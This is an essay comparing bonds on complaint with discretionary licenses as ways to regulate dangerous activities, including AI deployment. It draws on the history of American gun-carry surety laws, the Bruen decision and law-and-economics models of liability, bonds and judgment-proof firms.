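# Bonds on Complaint and Discretionary Licenses as Ways to Govern Powerful Technologies

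## Two ways to govern a dangerous activity

A discretionary license and a bond on complaint are two legal ways to control a dangerous activity. Under a discretionary license, people need an official's permission before they engage in the activity, and the official may refuse after judging the applicant's need, suitability or safety. Under a bond on complaint, anyone may engage in it without permission, but if somebody shows a judge good cause for fear, the person complained of must pledge money to continue. They lose the money if they break the peace. American states have used both to regulate carrying a pistol in public.

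Since October 2015, anyone aged 21 or over who may legally have a gun has been able to carry a concealed handgun in Maine without a permit, according to the State of Maine's *Summary of Public Law 2015, Chapter 327*. But under a section of the state code, the Maine Legislature's *Persons going armed without reasonable cause*, anyone with cause to fear an injury or a breach of the peace may still complain to a judge about a person who goes armed without good reason to fear an assault. The judge may order that person to find sureties, people who promise to pay a set sum if he breaks the peace, for a term of less than a year. If he refuses, he may go to jail. The rule was already in the Maine Legislature's revised statutes of 1840, four years after Massachusetts enacted a similar one.

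New York took the opposite course until June 2022. Anyone who wanted to carry a handgun for self-defense had to convince a licensing officer, usually a judge or a law enforcement officer, that they had "proper cause". *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court decision that struck down this requirement, describes how it worked. State courts took "proper cause" to mean a greater need for protection than the general community had, and living in a high-crime area did not count. Robert Nash, of Averill Park, applied in 2014 without citing any particular threat and received a license for hunting and target shooting only. In 2016 he asked an officer to lift the restriction, citing a string of recent robberies in his neighborhood. The officer refused after an informal hearing.

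Governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues surveyed American proposals for licensing AI and found that most would require a company or individual to get a license before deploying a model above some level of risk. A bond on complaint would let the developer deploy freely until someone showed cause for fear.

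### The parts of a regime

A license, as Guha and colleagues use the term, authorizes something the law otherwise prohibits. A bond is money that a person pledges or guarantees in advance and loses if they break a stated condition. A surety is a third party who promises to pay the bond if the person breaks the condition.

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when enforcement happens, and who enforces. Licenses and bonds on complaint differ in all three, but comparing actual laws requires finer categories. The table compares New York's license, as it stood before *Bruen*, with Maine's bond.

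| Part | Discretionary license (New York, before June 2022) | Bond on complaint (Maine) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Nobody may carry | Adults may carry, unless another law disarms them |
| Who starts the process | The person who wants to carry | Any person with cause to fear an injury or a breach of the peace |
| Who decides | A licensing officer, to whom the courts defer | A judge, with an appeal to the Superior Court |
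| Standard of proof | "Proper cause": a special need for self-protection | Cause to fear an injury or a breach of the peace |
| Who bears the burden | The applicant | The complainant, though the carrier's own cause to fear an assault is an answer |
| What the person must provide | Evidence of need and of good character | Sureties, in a sum that the judge sets |
| Whether the activity continues meanwhile | No | Yes, apart from any time under arrest or in jail |
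| What happens on breach | Up to 15 years in prison for carrying a loaded gun without a license | Loss of the pledged sum, besides any punishment for the offense itself |

The Maine Legislature's *Security to Keep the Peace*, the chapter of Maine law that contains the rule on going armed, sets out the general procedure for threatened offenses. The judge examines the complainant and any witnesses on oath, puts the complaint in writing and has the complainant sign it. If the judge finds just cause to fear an offense, the judge issues a warrant and an officer arrests the accused immediately. The accused then gives a defense. If the judge still fears an offense, the accused must enter a recognizance, a promise on the court's record in which the accused and the sureties acknowledge a debt to the state. The debt is void if the accused keeps the peace for the whole term. Otherwise the court may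 collect it, though it may also remit part of the penalty.

Besides supplying money, sureties can help supervise the accused. Under the Maine chapter, a surety who loses confidence in the accused may hand him over to the authorities and escape liability for any later breach. The New Hampshire General Court's *Surety of the Peace*, a similar statute, also lets a surety commit the bound person to the common jail. Each surety therefore has a reason to keep watch and a means of acting on what he sees, which a judge with a full docket lacks.

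The complaint trigger is what a complainant must show before someone can be required to post a bond for an otherwise free activity. It sets who may complain, what they must fear, and how good their grounds must be. New Hampshire allows a complaint from anyone who fears injury to himself, his family or his property, and the justice must then find "just cause to fear" it. A loose trigger brings in more warnings but also more spiteful complaints, which legislators have usually relied on procedure to limit. According to the U.S. Supreme Court in *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), nineteenth-century magistrates took evidence before they summoned the accused, could not require a bond for more than six months at a time, and could make an exception for a person who needed arms for self-defense.

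Counter-security, money that the complainant must pledge to cover the loss an unjustified complaint causes, is a more direct check. Maine's chapter has only a loosely similar rule. A judge who finds a complaint unfounded, frivolous or malicious may order the complainant to pay the costs of prosecution. The complainant pledges nothing beforehand, and the costs are the fees of the court, the officer and the witnesses, so the accused recovers nothing for the arrest or the lost day. That may be tolerable when the accused is a man with a pistol, but a company that had to post a very large bond on a groundless complaint would lose far more.

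### Four neighboring rules

A bond on complaint is most often confused with damages. In a damages suit, an injured person proves the injury and recovers a sum that matches the loss. A judge sets the amount of a bond before the feared injury occurs, based on a forecast of danger, and the person bound can forfeit it for breaching the peace even if nobody gets hurt. The forfeited money is owed to the state, so a victim who wants compensation still has to sue. Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it applies before an activity may begin and *ex post* if it applies afterward. Damages and bonds on complaint are both ex post, but the bond usually comes before the harm. In *Rahimi*, the U.S. Supreme Court accordingly described the old surety laws as a form of "preventive justice", a phrase from the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone.

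Everyone engaged in an activity must post a universal bond, whether or not anyone complains. American states commonly require oil companies to post one before they drill, to cover the cost of plugging the well, so nobody has to predict which companies will abandon their wells. But careful operators must tie up money, or pay a surety for its guarantee, on the same terms as careless ones, and people who can do neither stay out of the business. For them, a universal bond works much like a license that requires wealth.

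Compulsory insurance also applies to everyone in advance, but it pays the victims. The insurer covers the loss up to the policy limit in return for a premium. An insured driver who causes a crash may face only a higher premium the next year. A surety who pays out, by contrast, can ordinarily claim the whole amount back from the person bound, so whoever broke the condition bears the loss if they have the money.

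An injunction, like a bond on complaint, begins when somebody goes to court about a threat. The court orders the defendant to stop or to act in a particular way, and can punish disobedience as contempt. A bond leaves the activity lawful, but the person forfeits money for misconduct. The U.S. Supreme Court emphasized in *Bruen* that the surety laws let an accused person keep carrying a gun after posting the money. Someone who proved a special need avoided a fee under those laws, whereas a New Yorker without such a need faced a ban. This argument holds for people who can find sureties. The order is harsher than most injunctions for those who cannot, because they may be jailed, in Maine for as long as the bond would have lasted and in New Hampshire until they comply.

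### Objective licenses

Licenses vary in how much discretion they give officials. Authorities must grant an objective license to anyone who meets published criteria, such as a clean criminal record or a safety course. At the time of *Bruen*, 43 states licensed handgun carrying on this basis, which American lawyers call "shall issue". Six states and the District of Columbia had "may issue" laws, under which an official could deny an applicant who met every written requirement. Guha and colleagues find the same variation in other fields. Occupational licenses often depend on set education, training and tests, while export licensing agencies decide case by case.

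The two kinds are hard to keep separate in practice. American pesticide makers, for example, must "register" their products, but the Environmental Protection Agency approves a registration only after a detailed study of costs and benefits, so the registration is in effect a license. Slow processing can also turn an objective license into almost a refusal. AP's *Justice Department lawsuit alleges Los Angeles sheriff processes concealed carry licenses too slowly* (2025) describes a federal suit against the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. The complaint alleges that the department took an average of 281 days to begin processing applications for gun licenses, although state law requires an initial review within 90. The Justice Department also said that the county's data showed two approvals from more than 8,000 applications. The sheriff's department disputes the charge, saying that it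 has approved more than 19,000 applications since 2020, inherited a backlog and lacks staff. An overworked office may not intend to restrict anyone, but applicants cannot lawfully carry a gun while they wait.

### Mixed regimes

Legislators combine these parts freely. A license can come with a bond, as when an oil company needs both a drilling permit and security for cleanup. A complaint can also lead to a ban.

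Maine now has a law of that kind alongside its old bond. Voters approved it in November 2025, and it took effect on February 21, 2026, according to Maine Morning Star's *Maine’s new red flag law takes effect* (2026). Under the Maine Legislature's *Extreme Risk Protection Order Act* (2025), a relative, a household member or the police may petition a court, free of charge, to disarm someone. The petitioner must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the person poses a significant danger of injuring himself or someone else by having a weapon. If the petitioner proves this, the court must forbid the person to have dangerous weapons for up to a year, and violating the order is a crime. In an emergency, a judge can disarm him for up to 14 days without first notifying him. To end the order early, he needs "clear and convincing evidence" that the danger has passed, which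 is a higher standard than the petitioner had to meet.

No one pays any money at any point. A neighbor outside the household cannot file the petition, but he can go to the police or ask a judge for a bond. Under the state's earlier "yellow flag" law, only the police could file, and only after a medical evaluation (Bangor Daily News, 2026).

Canada's version of the bond has moved some way toward a ban. Section 810 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985) allows anyone who fears injury on reasonable grounds to take the matter to a justice. The justice may order the defendant into a recognizance, "with or without sureties", for up to 12 months, and may imprison him for up to 12 months if he refuses. The justice must also consider banning him from possessing firearms and other weapons, and must record the reasons for not imposing such a ban. A defendant who breaks the conditions can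 face a criminal charge, according to Steps to Justice's *section 810 recognizance*, a guide for the public. Canadians still call the order a peace bond, although third-party money has become optional and the order now relies largely on its conditions.

### Three questions

Because the names tell so little, three questions serve better for comparing one regime with another.

*What activity is lost?* Some of the loss is intended, as when a rule stops a violent man from carrying a gun. The rest is a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful and useful activity because of a rule's cost, delay or uncertainty. Under a license, part of this effect is easy to count because refusals like Nash's are recorded, but there is no record of people who never apply. Under a bond on complaint, the loss falls mainly on people who draw complaints or expect to, especially those whom no surety will back.

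*Does anyone enforce the rule, and against whom?* A licensing officer sees only the people who apply, so a license depends on police or inspectors to find the unlicensed. A bond on complaint relies on neighbors and relatives, who often know of a danger well before any official could. But if they are afraid to come forward, do not know that the procedure exists, or cannot see the danger, no one complains and the failure goes unnoticed. Both systems leave room for prejudice, because an official can judge an unpopular applicant unsuitable and a complainant can find an unpopular neighbor frightening.

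A bond gives little protection when the possible harm far exceeds any sum that could be posted. If a judge sets a bond of $10 million for an activity that could do $1 billion of damage, the forfeit would equal one percent of the loss. The threat of a lawsuit for the rest adds little if the person bound has few other assets, a condition economists call being judgment-proof. Raising the bond helps only until it exceeds what the person and the sureties can pay, and beyond that point it is in effect a ban. A licensing official can refuse an applicant of any means, but an official who grants a license by mistake has collected no money for the victims unless the license came with a bond or insurance.

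## How each regime changes a firm's choices

Economists have mostly compared safety regulation with liability for harm, the regimes most similar to these two. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which controls a risk better: whether the authorities or the firm know more about the danger, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run. A discretionary license is a kind of safety regulation. A bond on complaint is closer to liability, except that it can put more money at stake than the firm owns.

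### Liability and safety regulation

A firm usually knows its own operations better than an official does. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumed that a regulator knows the range of harms in an industry but not how much harm any particular firm could do. The regulator therefore has to set one standard for everyone, and the best single standard suits a firm that poses average danger. Safer firms spend too much on precautions and more dangerous firms too little. Under liability, each firm can fit its care to its own risk. Under discretionary licensing, an official examines applicants one at a time to avoid a uniform standard, but this works only to the extent that the official can learn what each applicant knows.

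Firms do not always know their own risks, though. Perrings (1989) pointed out in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* that when an activity has no precedent, firms have little incentive to look for disasters like the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide. Shavell extended his model to a regulator who knows something firms do not about the danger. If firms underestimate the risk, liability alone leads them to take too little care, and a safety standard can correct the mistake.

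Limited assets and the chance of escaping suit both weaken liability. In Shavell's model, a firm chooses its spending on care, *x*, to minimize

*x* + *p*(*x*) × (chance of suit) × (harm or assets, whichever is smaller),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care. Society would want the firm to minimize *x* + *p*(*x*) × harm. The two agree only when suit is certain and the firm can pay in full. Victims of pollution or of a slow-acting poison may never sue, because they cannot trace the harm to its source or because each of them loses little. A safety standard avoids both problems, since the firm must meet it before starting, whatever its assets.

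The cost of running each system depends on the activity. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave the example of cutting down a tree in one's yard, where the threat of a suit is cheaper than a permit system. With air pollution, rules are cheaper than separate suits by everyone affected. A bond on complaint costs the public little while complaints are rare. But each complaint requires a judge to forecast a danger, which is often harder than measuring damage that has already happened.

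Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability should be the main way to control the risk of ordinary accidents, while activities that seriously endanger health or the environment need direct regulation. In his model, using both is better in many cases than using either alone. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it. But if firms have too few assets or are too unlikely to be sued, liability doesn't lead them to do more than the standard requires.

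### The judgment-proof problem

Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage loses $30,000, the same as if the damage had been $30,000. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, concluded that people and firms therefore take up dangerous activities too readily and take too little care in carrying them out. His example was an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

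Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem, because if the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the victims. Some risk-averse people will still insure, but in Shavell's model those with few enough assets buy no coverage.

Suppose a firm with $300 million in assets runs an activity that could cause $2 billion of harm, and a $20 million precaution would cut the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%. Suppose also that victims always sue and that the firm must pay for any harm it causes, up to the limit of its assets. The precaution reduces expected harm by $60 million (0.03 × $2 billion), three times its cost. But it reduces the firm's own expected loss by only $9 million (0.03 × $300 million), so the firm skips it. The precaution would save the firm money only if an accident would cost it more than about $667 million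 ($20 million ÷ 0.03).

The firm's limited assets also distort its decision about whether to operate. The precaution costs $20 million and leaves $20 million in expected harm, so the activity benefits society only if it earns more than $40 million. Without the precaution, the firm expects to lose 0.04 × $300 million, or $12 million, so it will go ahead with a project that earns $15 million and imposes $80 million of expected harm.

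The analysis so far assumes strict liability, under which the firm pays whether or not it was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take due care, and Shavell showed that this gives it a stronger incentive to be careful. If a court would treat the $20 million precaution as due care, taking it relieves the firm of the whole $12 million expected loss. That is still less than the precaution costs, but the amount the firm must have at stake for the precaution to be worth taking falls from $667 million to $500 million.

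This advantage depends on knowing what a court will accept as due care. The published version of Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson's paper (1990) showed that uncertainty about the legal standard distorts a firm's choice. In their model, more care makes accidents less costly or less likely, and it improves the firm's chance of escaping liability if one occurs. A firm that knows the standard fairly closely may take too much care, because a little extra may greatly reduce its chance of liability. When the standard is very uncertain, extra care hardly changes that chance, and the firm takes too little. In 1987, Kolstad and colleagues had cited genetic engineering as a technology where courts would have trouble deciding what care was appropriate.

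They found that a minimum safety standard can correct part of the shortfall, and that the regulator should set it below the level that would be right without liability. The proofs needed correction. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) noted in a comment on the article that a firm should count the damages it expects to pay in the cases where a court finds it liable, which may differ from average damages. They showed that the argument holds if courts award expected rather than actual damages and if the chance of an accident does not depend on the uncertainty about the court's view. These assumptions are mild, so there is still a case for combining a standard with liability.

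### What a bond adds

Suppose a court requires the firm in the example to post a $700 million bond with money from outside the firm, such as a surety's. An accident would then cost the firm and its backers $1 billion, so the precaution lowers their expected loss by 0.03 × $1 billion, or $30 million. The firm takes the precaution if its backers' potential loss affects its decision. The bond can be much smaller than the $2 billion harm, as long as it is large enough that the precaution saves the firm and its backers more than it costs.

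Having $1 billion at stake does not fully correct a firm's decision to operate. A careful firm spends $20 million on the precaution and expects to lose $10 million, for a total cost of $30 million, while society's cost is still $40 million. Projects that earn between $30 million and $40 million will therefore go ahead when they should not.

A bond on complaint is also uncertain. Let *q* be the probability that somebody complains successfully and the court demands the bond. If careful and careless firms face the same *q*, the precaution pays when

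0.03 × (300 + 700*q*) ≥ 20,

with the amounts in millions of dollars. This requires *q* to be at least about 0.52. If fewer than half of firms ever face a demand for a bond, the threat is too weak to change the choice in this example.

Fewer complaints are enough if they fall mainly on careless firms. Let *q*₁ be the probability of a bond for a firm without the precaution and *q*₂ the probability for a firm with it. The condition becomes

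0.04 × (300 + 700*q*₁) − 0.01 × (300 + 700*q*₂) ≥ 20.

A careful firm now gains both from having fewer accidents and from being less likely to have to post the bond. If careful firms face a 10% chance of having to post it, careless firms need to face a chance of only about 42%. If careful firms never draw a successful complaint, 39% is enough.

| What is at stake for the firm and its backers | Saving from the $20 million precaution | Does the firm take it? |
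|---|---|---|
| The firm's $300 million only | $9 million | No |
| Plus a $700 million bond, certain | $30 million | Yes |
| Plus the bond, 40% chance for every firm | $17.4 million | No |
| Plus the bond, 45% chance if careless and 10% if careful | $20.9 million | Yes |
| The full $2 billion | $60 million | Yes |

These conditions assume that the firm must decide on the precaution before it knows whether anyone will complain. If it can install the precaution later, it may do better to wait. Firms that received a complaint would then make the right choice, while the rest would stay careless.

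### How a surety changes behavior

In the example, the surety's right to claim its money back from the firm is worthless because paying for the accident has already used up the firm's $300 million. The surety bears the $700 million, and the firm's owners lose no more than they would have without the bond. The bond therefore changes the firm's behavior only through how the surety prices it, what collateral the surety takes, and how closely the surety monitors the firm before any accident.

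Pricing works if the surety can tell whether the firm has taken the precaution. Ignoring overhead and any recovery from the firm, a surety would charge a careful firm 1% of $700 million, or $7 million, and a careless one 4%, or $28 million. The $21 million difference, added to the $9 million the precaution saves the firm in its own expected losses, supplies the $30 million incentive. A surety that cannot tell careful firms from careless ones has to charge both the same premium. If that premium is $14 million, the incentive falls slightly below $9 million, because paying it leaves the firm with $14 million less to lose.

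Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that compulsory liability insurance improves care when insurers can observe it and reduces care when they cannot. Besides setting prices, insurers can monitor firms, refuse to insure them, or make coverage conditional on safety practices, according to Trout (2025) in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*. A surety could use similar methods.

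Collateral matters mainly when it comes from outside the firm. If a parent company pledges $400 million that victims could not otherwise reach, it has a direct reason to insist on the precaution, since it now has that much more to lose. Pledging cash from the firm's own $300 million adds nothing to what an accident would cost the firm, but it does stop the owners from taking that money out of the business before an accident.

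Taking collateral can also exclude firms that should operate. Shavell illustrated this with an activity that has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, whatever care people take. Two-thirds of people gain 5 from it and the rest gain 15. The expected harm is 10, so only those who gain 15 should take part. A minimum asset requirement would have to be 50 to keep the others out, but it would also exclude people who gain 15 and own less than 50. If people could instead buy insurance to meet a requirement of 100, anyone with assets of at least 10 could take part, and the cost would deter everyone who gains only 5. Shavell also found that the best requirement may be below the full harm even when insurers can observe care, because some people cannot afford the premium for full coverage.

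Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy identified three obstacles to bonds in *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (working paper, 1991; revised version published 1993): moral hazard (the temptation to misbehave when somebody else bears the cost), liquidity constraints and legal restrictions. Their example was farm pollution, which runs off many fields at once. All three can affect a bond on complaint. A government that keeps forfeited money has a reason to find a breach where there was none. A solvent firm may lack the cash to post the bond, and the law may cap the bond's size or length.

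### Projects that never begin

Suppose the firm is considering another project, which would earn $20 million before the costs of care and liability. Under a discretionary license, it must spend $10 million on an application that has a 20% chance of refusal. Even if the official approves, the delay cuts the profit by 40%, to $12 million. The project's expected value is 0.8 × $12 million − $10 million, or −$0.4 million, so the firm does not apply.

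Under a bond on complaint, the firm starts at once and faces a 25% chance of having to post a bond with a $14 million premium. The project is worth $20 million − 0.25 × $14 million, or $16.5 million. A universal bond at the same premium would leave it worth $6 million. In this example, even the universal bond costs the firm less than the license, because it involves neither delay nor a risk of refusal.

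The result depends on how quickly the licensing office works. If the delay reduced the profit by 30% instead of 40%, the project would be worth $1.2 million under the license and the firm would apply. A license can also encourage investment if approval protects a firm from later suits. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer argued that when innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, safety standards set in advance can raise welfare by reducing the risk of litigation. They thought compliance should rule out liability altogether in some situations.

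The bond's advantage can disappear if the surety demands collateral. If the surety wants half of the $700 million in cash, the firm would need $350 million, more than everything it owns. Shavell noted in 2005 that a firm able to borrow against its future profits can pay an insurance premium it could not otherwise afford. But no lender would advance $350 million against a project that earns $20 million. The bond is in effect a ban for this firm, while a larger competitor with the same project and safety record can post the cash and continue. A firm that draws a complaint may also have to close a project it has already paid to build, whereas a firm refused a license loses mainly the cost of applying.

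Whether the loss of a project is a chilling effect or a success depends on the project's risk. If the $20 million project were as dangerous as the activity in the first example, it would cost society $40 million even with the precaution, so stopping it would be a gain. A licensing office deters useful activity when it puts safe projects through the same process as dangerous ones, and a bond on complaint does so when complainants cannot tell safe projects from dangerous ones.

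### Who complains

The value of *q* depends on private people, who may bring too many or too few complaints because their reasons for going to court can differ from society's. Shavell (1981), in *The Social versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, observed that plaintiffs consider their own legal expenses but not the defendant's, which tends to produce too many suits. They also ignore the benefit to others of deterring future harm, which tends to produce too few. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, applied this reasoning to litigation generally, including whether to settle and how much to spend on a trial.

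Complaints are likely to be too few when the harm is spread thinly. Suppose the $2 billion of harm in the first example would fall equally on 2 million people, at $1,000 each. The precaution is worth 0.03 × $1,000, or $30, to each of them. If a complaint costs $50,000 in lawyers' and experts' fees, nobody acting alone has a financial reason to file it, although together they would gain $60 million from the precaution.

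In a damages suit, lawyers can sometimes solve this problem by representing many victims at once for a share of the award. But a complaint that leads only to a bond produces no award to share. Complainants must also act before an accident, when few may know they are at risk. A legislature could pay successful complainants or appoint a public official to complain on behalf of scattered victims, but the official would need much of the information a licensing officer needs.

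A commercial rival has a much stronger motive. If tying up a competitor for a few months would bring the rival $5 million in profit, a 2% chance of success is worth $100,000, twice the cost of filing. Rivals have reason to choose targets by the business they might win, so a careful firm with many customers may be a better target than a careless one with few. Complaints of this kind make care less attractive. In the example, if careful firms faced a 60% chance of a bond and careless firms 40%, the precaution would save the firm $16 million, less than it would if both faced 40%.

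Counter-security would discourage the rival from complaining. If the rival had to pledge the $14 million premium and lose it whenever a complaint failed, a complaint with a 2% chance of success would cost it an expected $13.7 million. But the same pledge would stop a resident with a well-founded fear and modest savings from complaining, and a pledge the resident could afford would not deter the rival. A judge could require the larger pledge only from competitors, but a rival might then pay someone else to complain.

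## Sureties of the peace and licenses to carry guns

English magistrates took bonds from people who posed a threat centuries before any American state applied the practice to carrying pistols. *A History of the Common Law Peace Bond* (2001) links the rise of the surety of the peace to the decline of frankpledge in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Under frankpledge, small groups of men answered for one another's conduct.

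William Blackstone described the mature procedure in the fourth volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769). A person who feared that someone would burn his house, or kill, imprison or beat him, could go to a justice of the peace. He had to swear that he feared death or bodily harm and was not acting from malice or merely to annoy. He also had to show a good reason for his fear, such as threats or an ambush. The justice then had to grant the surety. Wives could use the procedure against their husbands, and husbands against their wives.

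The person complained of, together with one or more sureties, entered a recognizance, a bond acknowledging a debt to the Crown. In Blackstone's example, the debt was £100 and became void if the person came to court on a set day and kept the peace until then. The court could discharge or continue the bond, which also ended if the complainant released it or failed to appear and ask for more time. Anyone who could not find sureties went to jail until he did. A person bound toward one complainant forfeited the money by attacking or threatening that complainant. A person bound toward everyone forfeited it by any unlawful act that broke the peace or tended to break it, though insults and simple trespass did not count.

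Justices could also demand a broader bond for good behavior from people such as common drunkards and night-walkers, whose conduct was scandalous but might not threaten anyone in particular. The U.S. Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in 2026.

The oath against malice partly substituted for counter-security. It cost an honest complainant nothing, so poor people could use the procedure, but it deterred only those who were afraid to lie under oath.

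### The Massachusetts statute

Massachusetts adapted the procedure to weapons in 1836. The new section covered anyone who went armed with a dirk, dagger, sword, pistol "or other offensive and dangerous weapon", whether openly or not. Going armed in a way that terrified people was already a crime in the state, but the new section applied to people who had committed no crime.

Its first condition was that the person had no reasonable cause to fear an assault, or violence to himself, his family or his property. A man who had received threats could therefore answer a complaint by proving them. The second condition was that somebody with "reasonable cause to fear an injury, or breach of the peace" had complained. If both conditions held, a magistrate could require sureties for up to six months, and the accused could appeal. The magistrate could decline to require sureties, whereas Blackstone's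 justice had to require them once the complainant had sworn and shown good cause.

How far the law reached depends mostly on the second condition. In *The Myth of the “Massachusetts Model”* (Duke Center for Firearms Law, 2022), the law professor Robert Leider cited a form for Wisconsin justices that required the complainant to state reasonable cause to fear injury by the accused. By that standard, it was not enough to complain that a man carried a pistol. The ordinary surety procedure dealt with people who had threatened an offense. Under the section, a man who had threatened nobody aloud could also face a bond if his neighbors had some other good reason to fear him.

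Nine other jurisdictions copied the section. The table gives the dates, taken from Leider's work, and the main criminal or licensing law that each jurisdiction used to control carrying.

| Jurisdiction | Surety law on going armed | Main criminal or licensing law on carrying |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 1836 | 1906, license to carry |
| Wisconsin | 1839 | 1872, concealed weapons |
| Maine | 1840 | 1917, concealed weapons without a license |
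| Michigan | 1846 | 1887, concealed weapons |
| Virginia | 1848 | 1838, concealed weapons |
| Minnesota | 1851 | 1917, concealed weapons |
| Oregon | 1853 | 1885, concealed weapons |
| District of Columbia | 1857 | 1857, all carrying in the City of Washington; concealed weapons only from 1858 |
| Pennsylvania | 1860 | 1850, concealed weapons; statewide from 1875 |
| West Virginia | 1870 | By 1887, handguns carried openly or concealed |

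The copies differed. Virginia's text, reprinted in Leider and Lund (2021), *Amicus Brief of Professors Robert Leider and Nelson Lund*, allowed sureties for twelve months and did not mention a complainant. Read alone, it let a magistrate bind a man who went armed without good cause even if nobody feared him. West Virginia enacted a nearly identical law after it separated from Virginia. Both laws were closer than the Massachusetts original to New York's later license, because the only condition in Virginia's text was the carrier's need for a weapon.

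### The comparison in *Bruen*

New York began licensing in 1905, when it made it a misdemeanor to carry a concealed pistol in a city or village without a magistrate's written permission. The Sullivan Law of 1911 extended the license requirement to owning a handgun, and in 1913 legislators added the "proper cause" test. Defending the test before the Supreme Court, the state's lawyers argued that the surety laws were its direct precursor, since both depended on whether a person had a special reason to go armed.

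Justice Clarence Thomas (2022), writing for the majority in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association, Inc. v. Bruen*, rejected the comparison. Besides contrasting a fee with a ban, he wrote that everyone started with a right to carry under the surety laws, and only a specific showing by someone else could burden it. New York had also argued that carrying a gun in a populated place was itself a breach of the peace, so any complaint would succeed. Thomas answered that legislators would then have had no reason to require complainants to show a reasonable fear.

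His point about the burden of proof is strong, at least for the Massachusetts text, which required a person carrying a gun to justify himself only if someone feared him. From 2008 to 2017, Brandon Koch, the other individual plaintiff in *Bruen*, held a license restricted to hunting and target shooting, though nobody had accused him of anything. When he asked an officer to lift the restriction, the officer agreed only to let him also carry on his way to and from work.

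Thomas was less convincing when he argued that the bond was a light burden. He observed that New York had no evidence of the average size of a bond, cited Blackstone's remark that sureties were for prevention and not punishment, and concluded that the burden was probably too small to matter. But a preventive measure can be expensive, and the lack of evidence about the average bond doesn't show that it was small.

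### The enforcement record

Thomas knew of only one recorded case under the surety laws. In Worcester County, Massachusetts, in 1853, a complainant alleged that a man named Bullock had threatened to beat, wound, maim and kill. The justice of the peace declined to require a surety.

Robert Leider, in *Constitutional Liquidation, Surety Laws, and the Right to Bear Arms*, searched nineteenth-century newspapers and found three incidents in which a court demanded sureties or a bond from people who had carried weapons peacefully. The defendants in all three were Black.

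Boston police arrested Isaac and Charles Snowden in April 1851 as they walked up and down outside the courthouse at one in the morning. The watchmen testified that the men had threatened nobody. Isaac was carrying a loaded pistol and a butcher knife, which the defense said were for protection. The charge was the crime of going armed to the terror of the people, not a complaint under the surety statute. The justice ordered Charles to find a surety and fined Isaac $1 plus $6 in costs. Isaac had to post a $500 bond to appeal. The prosecutor later dropped the case because Isaac had behaved peacefully in the meantime.

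*The Liberator*, an antislavery newspaper, blamed the conviction on the defendants' race and poverty. It pointed out that the same judge had just set bail at $200 for Daniel Webster's son Fletcher, who was accused of knocking down a watchman. Isaac's $500 shows that a Boston magistrate could ask a poor man for a large sum, but it was security for an appeal, so we can't infer from it what an ordinary surety cost.

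The other two incidents happened in Washington. In 1859 police arrested two men with loaded pistols at a fair. The men lost the pistols, and a court ordered them to pay costs and give security to keep the peace. In 1887 a judge took a personal bond from Lucas Dabney, who had openly carried a loaded revolver for self-defense, and told him to leave his weapons at home. The newspaper reports do not make clear which law either court applied. In both cases the bond came with disarmament, so the men did not simply pay a fee and go on carrying.

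Leider also found no decision on the surety laws by a court of record in any of the ten jurisdictions. Percy Bridgham, a Boston lawyer, reported in 1891 that the clerk of the city's Municipal Court had seen no complaint under the surety statute in the past year. Gun-control advocates have offered other examples, some of them mistaken. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, one case on a list by the advocacy group Everytown involved no surety. The defendant, in Portland, Oregon, was fined $14 and jailed for two days for breaking a city ordinance against concealed weapons.

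### Leider and Cornell

Saul Cornell, a historian at Fordham University, thinks the surety laws severely restricted carrying arms. In his account, states outside the slaveholding South followed a "Massachusetts model" that forbade people to go armed except in unusual situations. His main authority on the statute's meaning is Peter Oxenbridge Thacher, a Boston judge who told a grand jury in the 1830s that nobody could go armed without reasonable cause to fear violence.

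Leider answers that Thacher was welcoming the jurors, not deciding a case, and that he left out the complainant's part of the statute. Other lawyers understood the law differently. Bridgham, who answered readers' legal questions in the *Boston Globe*, told them that no Massachusetts statute expressly forbade carrying weapons, though a person who carried them might have to give a bond. In 1896 the state's highest court upheld a ban on armed parades without mentioning the surety law. Leider argues that the court would surely have said so if Massachusetts had prohibited most carrying for sixty years.

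Some of Leider's own evidence supports Cornell. A Massachusetts legislator referred in 1840 to "the law forbidding individuals to carry arms", and the commissioners who drafted Pennsylvania's version wanted to prevent the unnecessary carrying of deadly weapons. Leider accepts that legislators may have intended a broad restriction, but he argues that intentions alone cannot settle what the Constitution allows. In his view, that requires serious debate about the right, a regular practice and public acceptance, and he finds none of these for the surety laws.

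The two also disagree about why so few cases survive. According to Leider, Cornell argued that people in Massachusetts rarely carried weapons and that few records of rural New England justices survive. Leider replied that newspapers in the surety states printed repeated complaints about armed men, and that residents of Green Bay petitioned Wisconsin for a ban on concealed weapons in 1841, two years after the surety law passed. Newspapers also covered the lower courts closely. His search of one newspaper database for "carrying concealed weapons" produced 24,531 results from 1800 to 1900, including reports of more arrests than he could count.

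This makes it unlikely that magistrates enforced the surety laws widely, but it is weaker evidence that they almost never did. That is because surety complaints had no standard name as distinctive as "carrying concealed weapons", and a bond to keep the peace may have been less newsworthy than an arrest. Leider himself says the question needs archival research.

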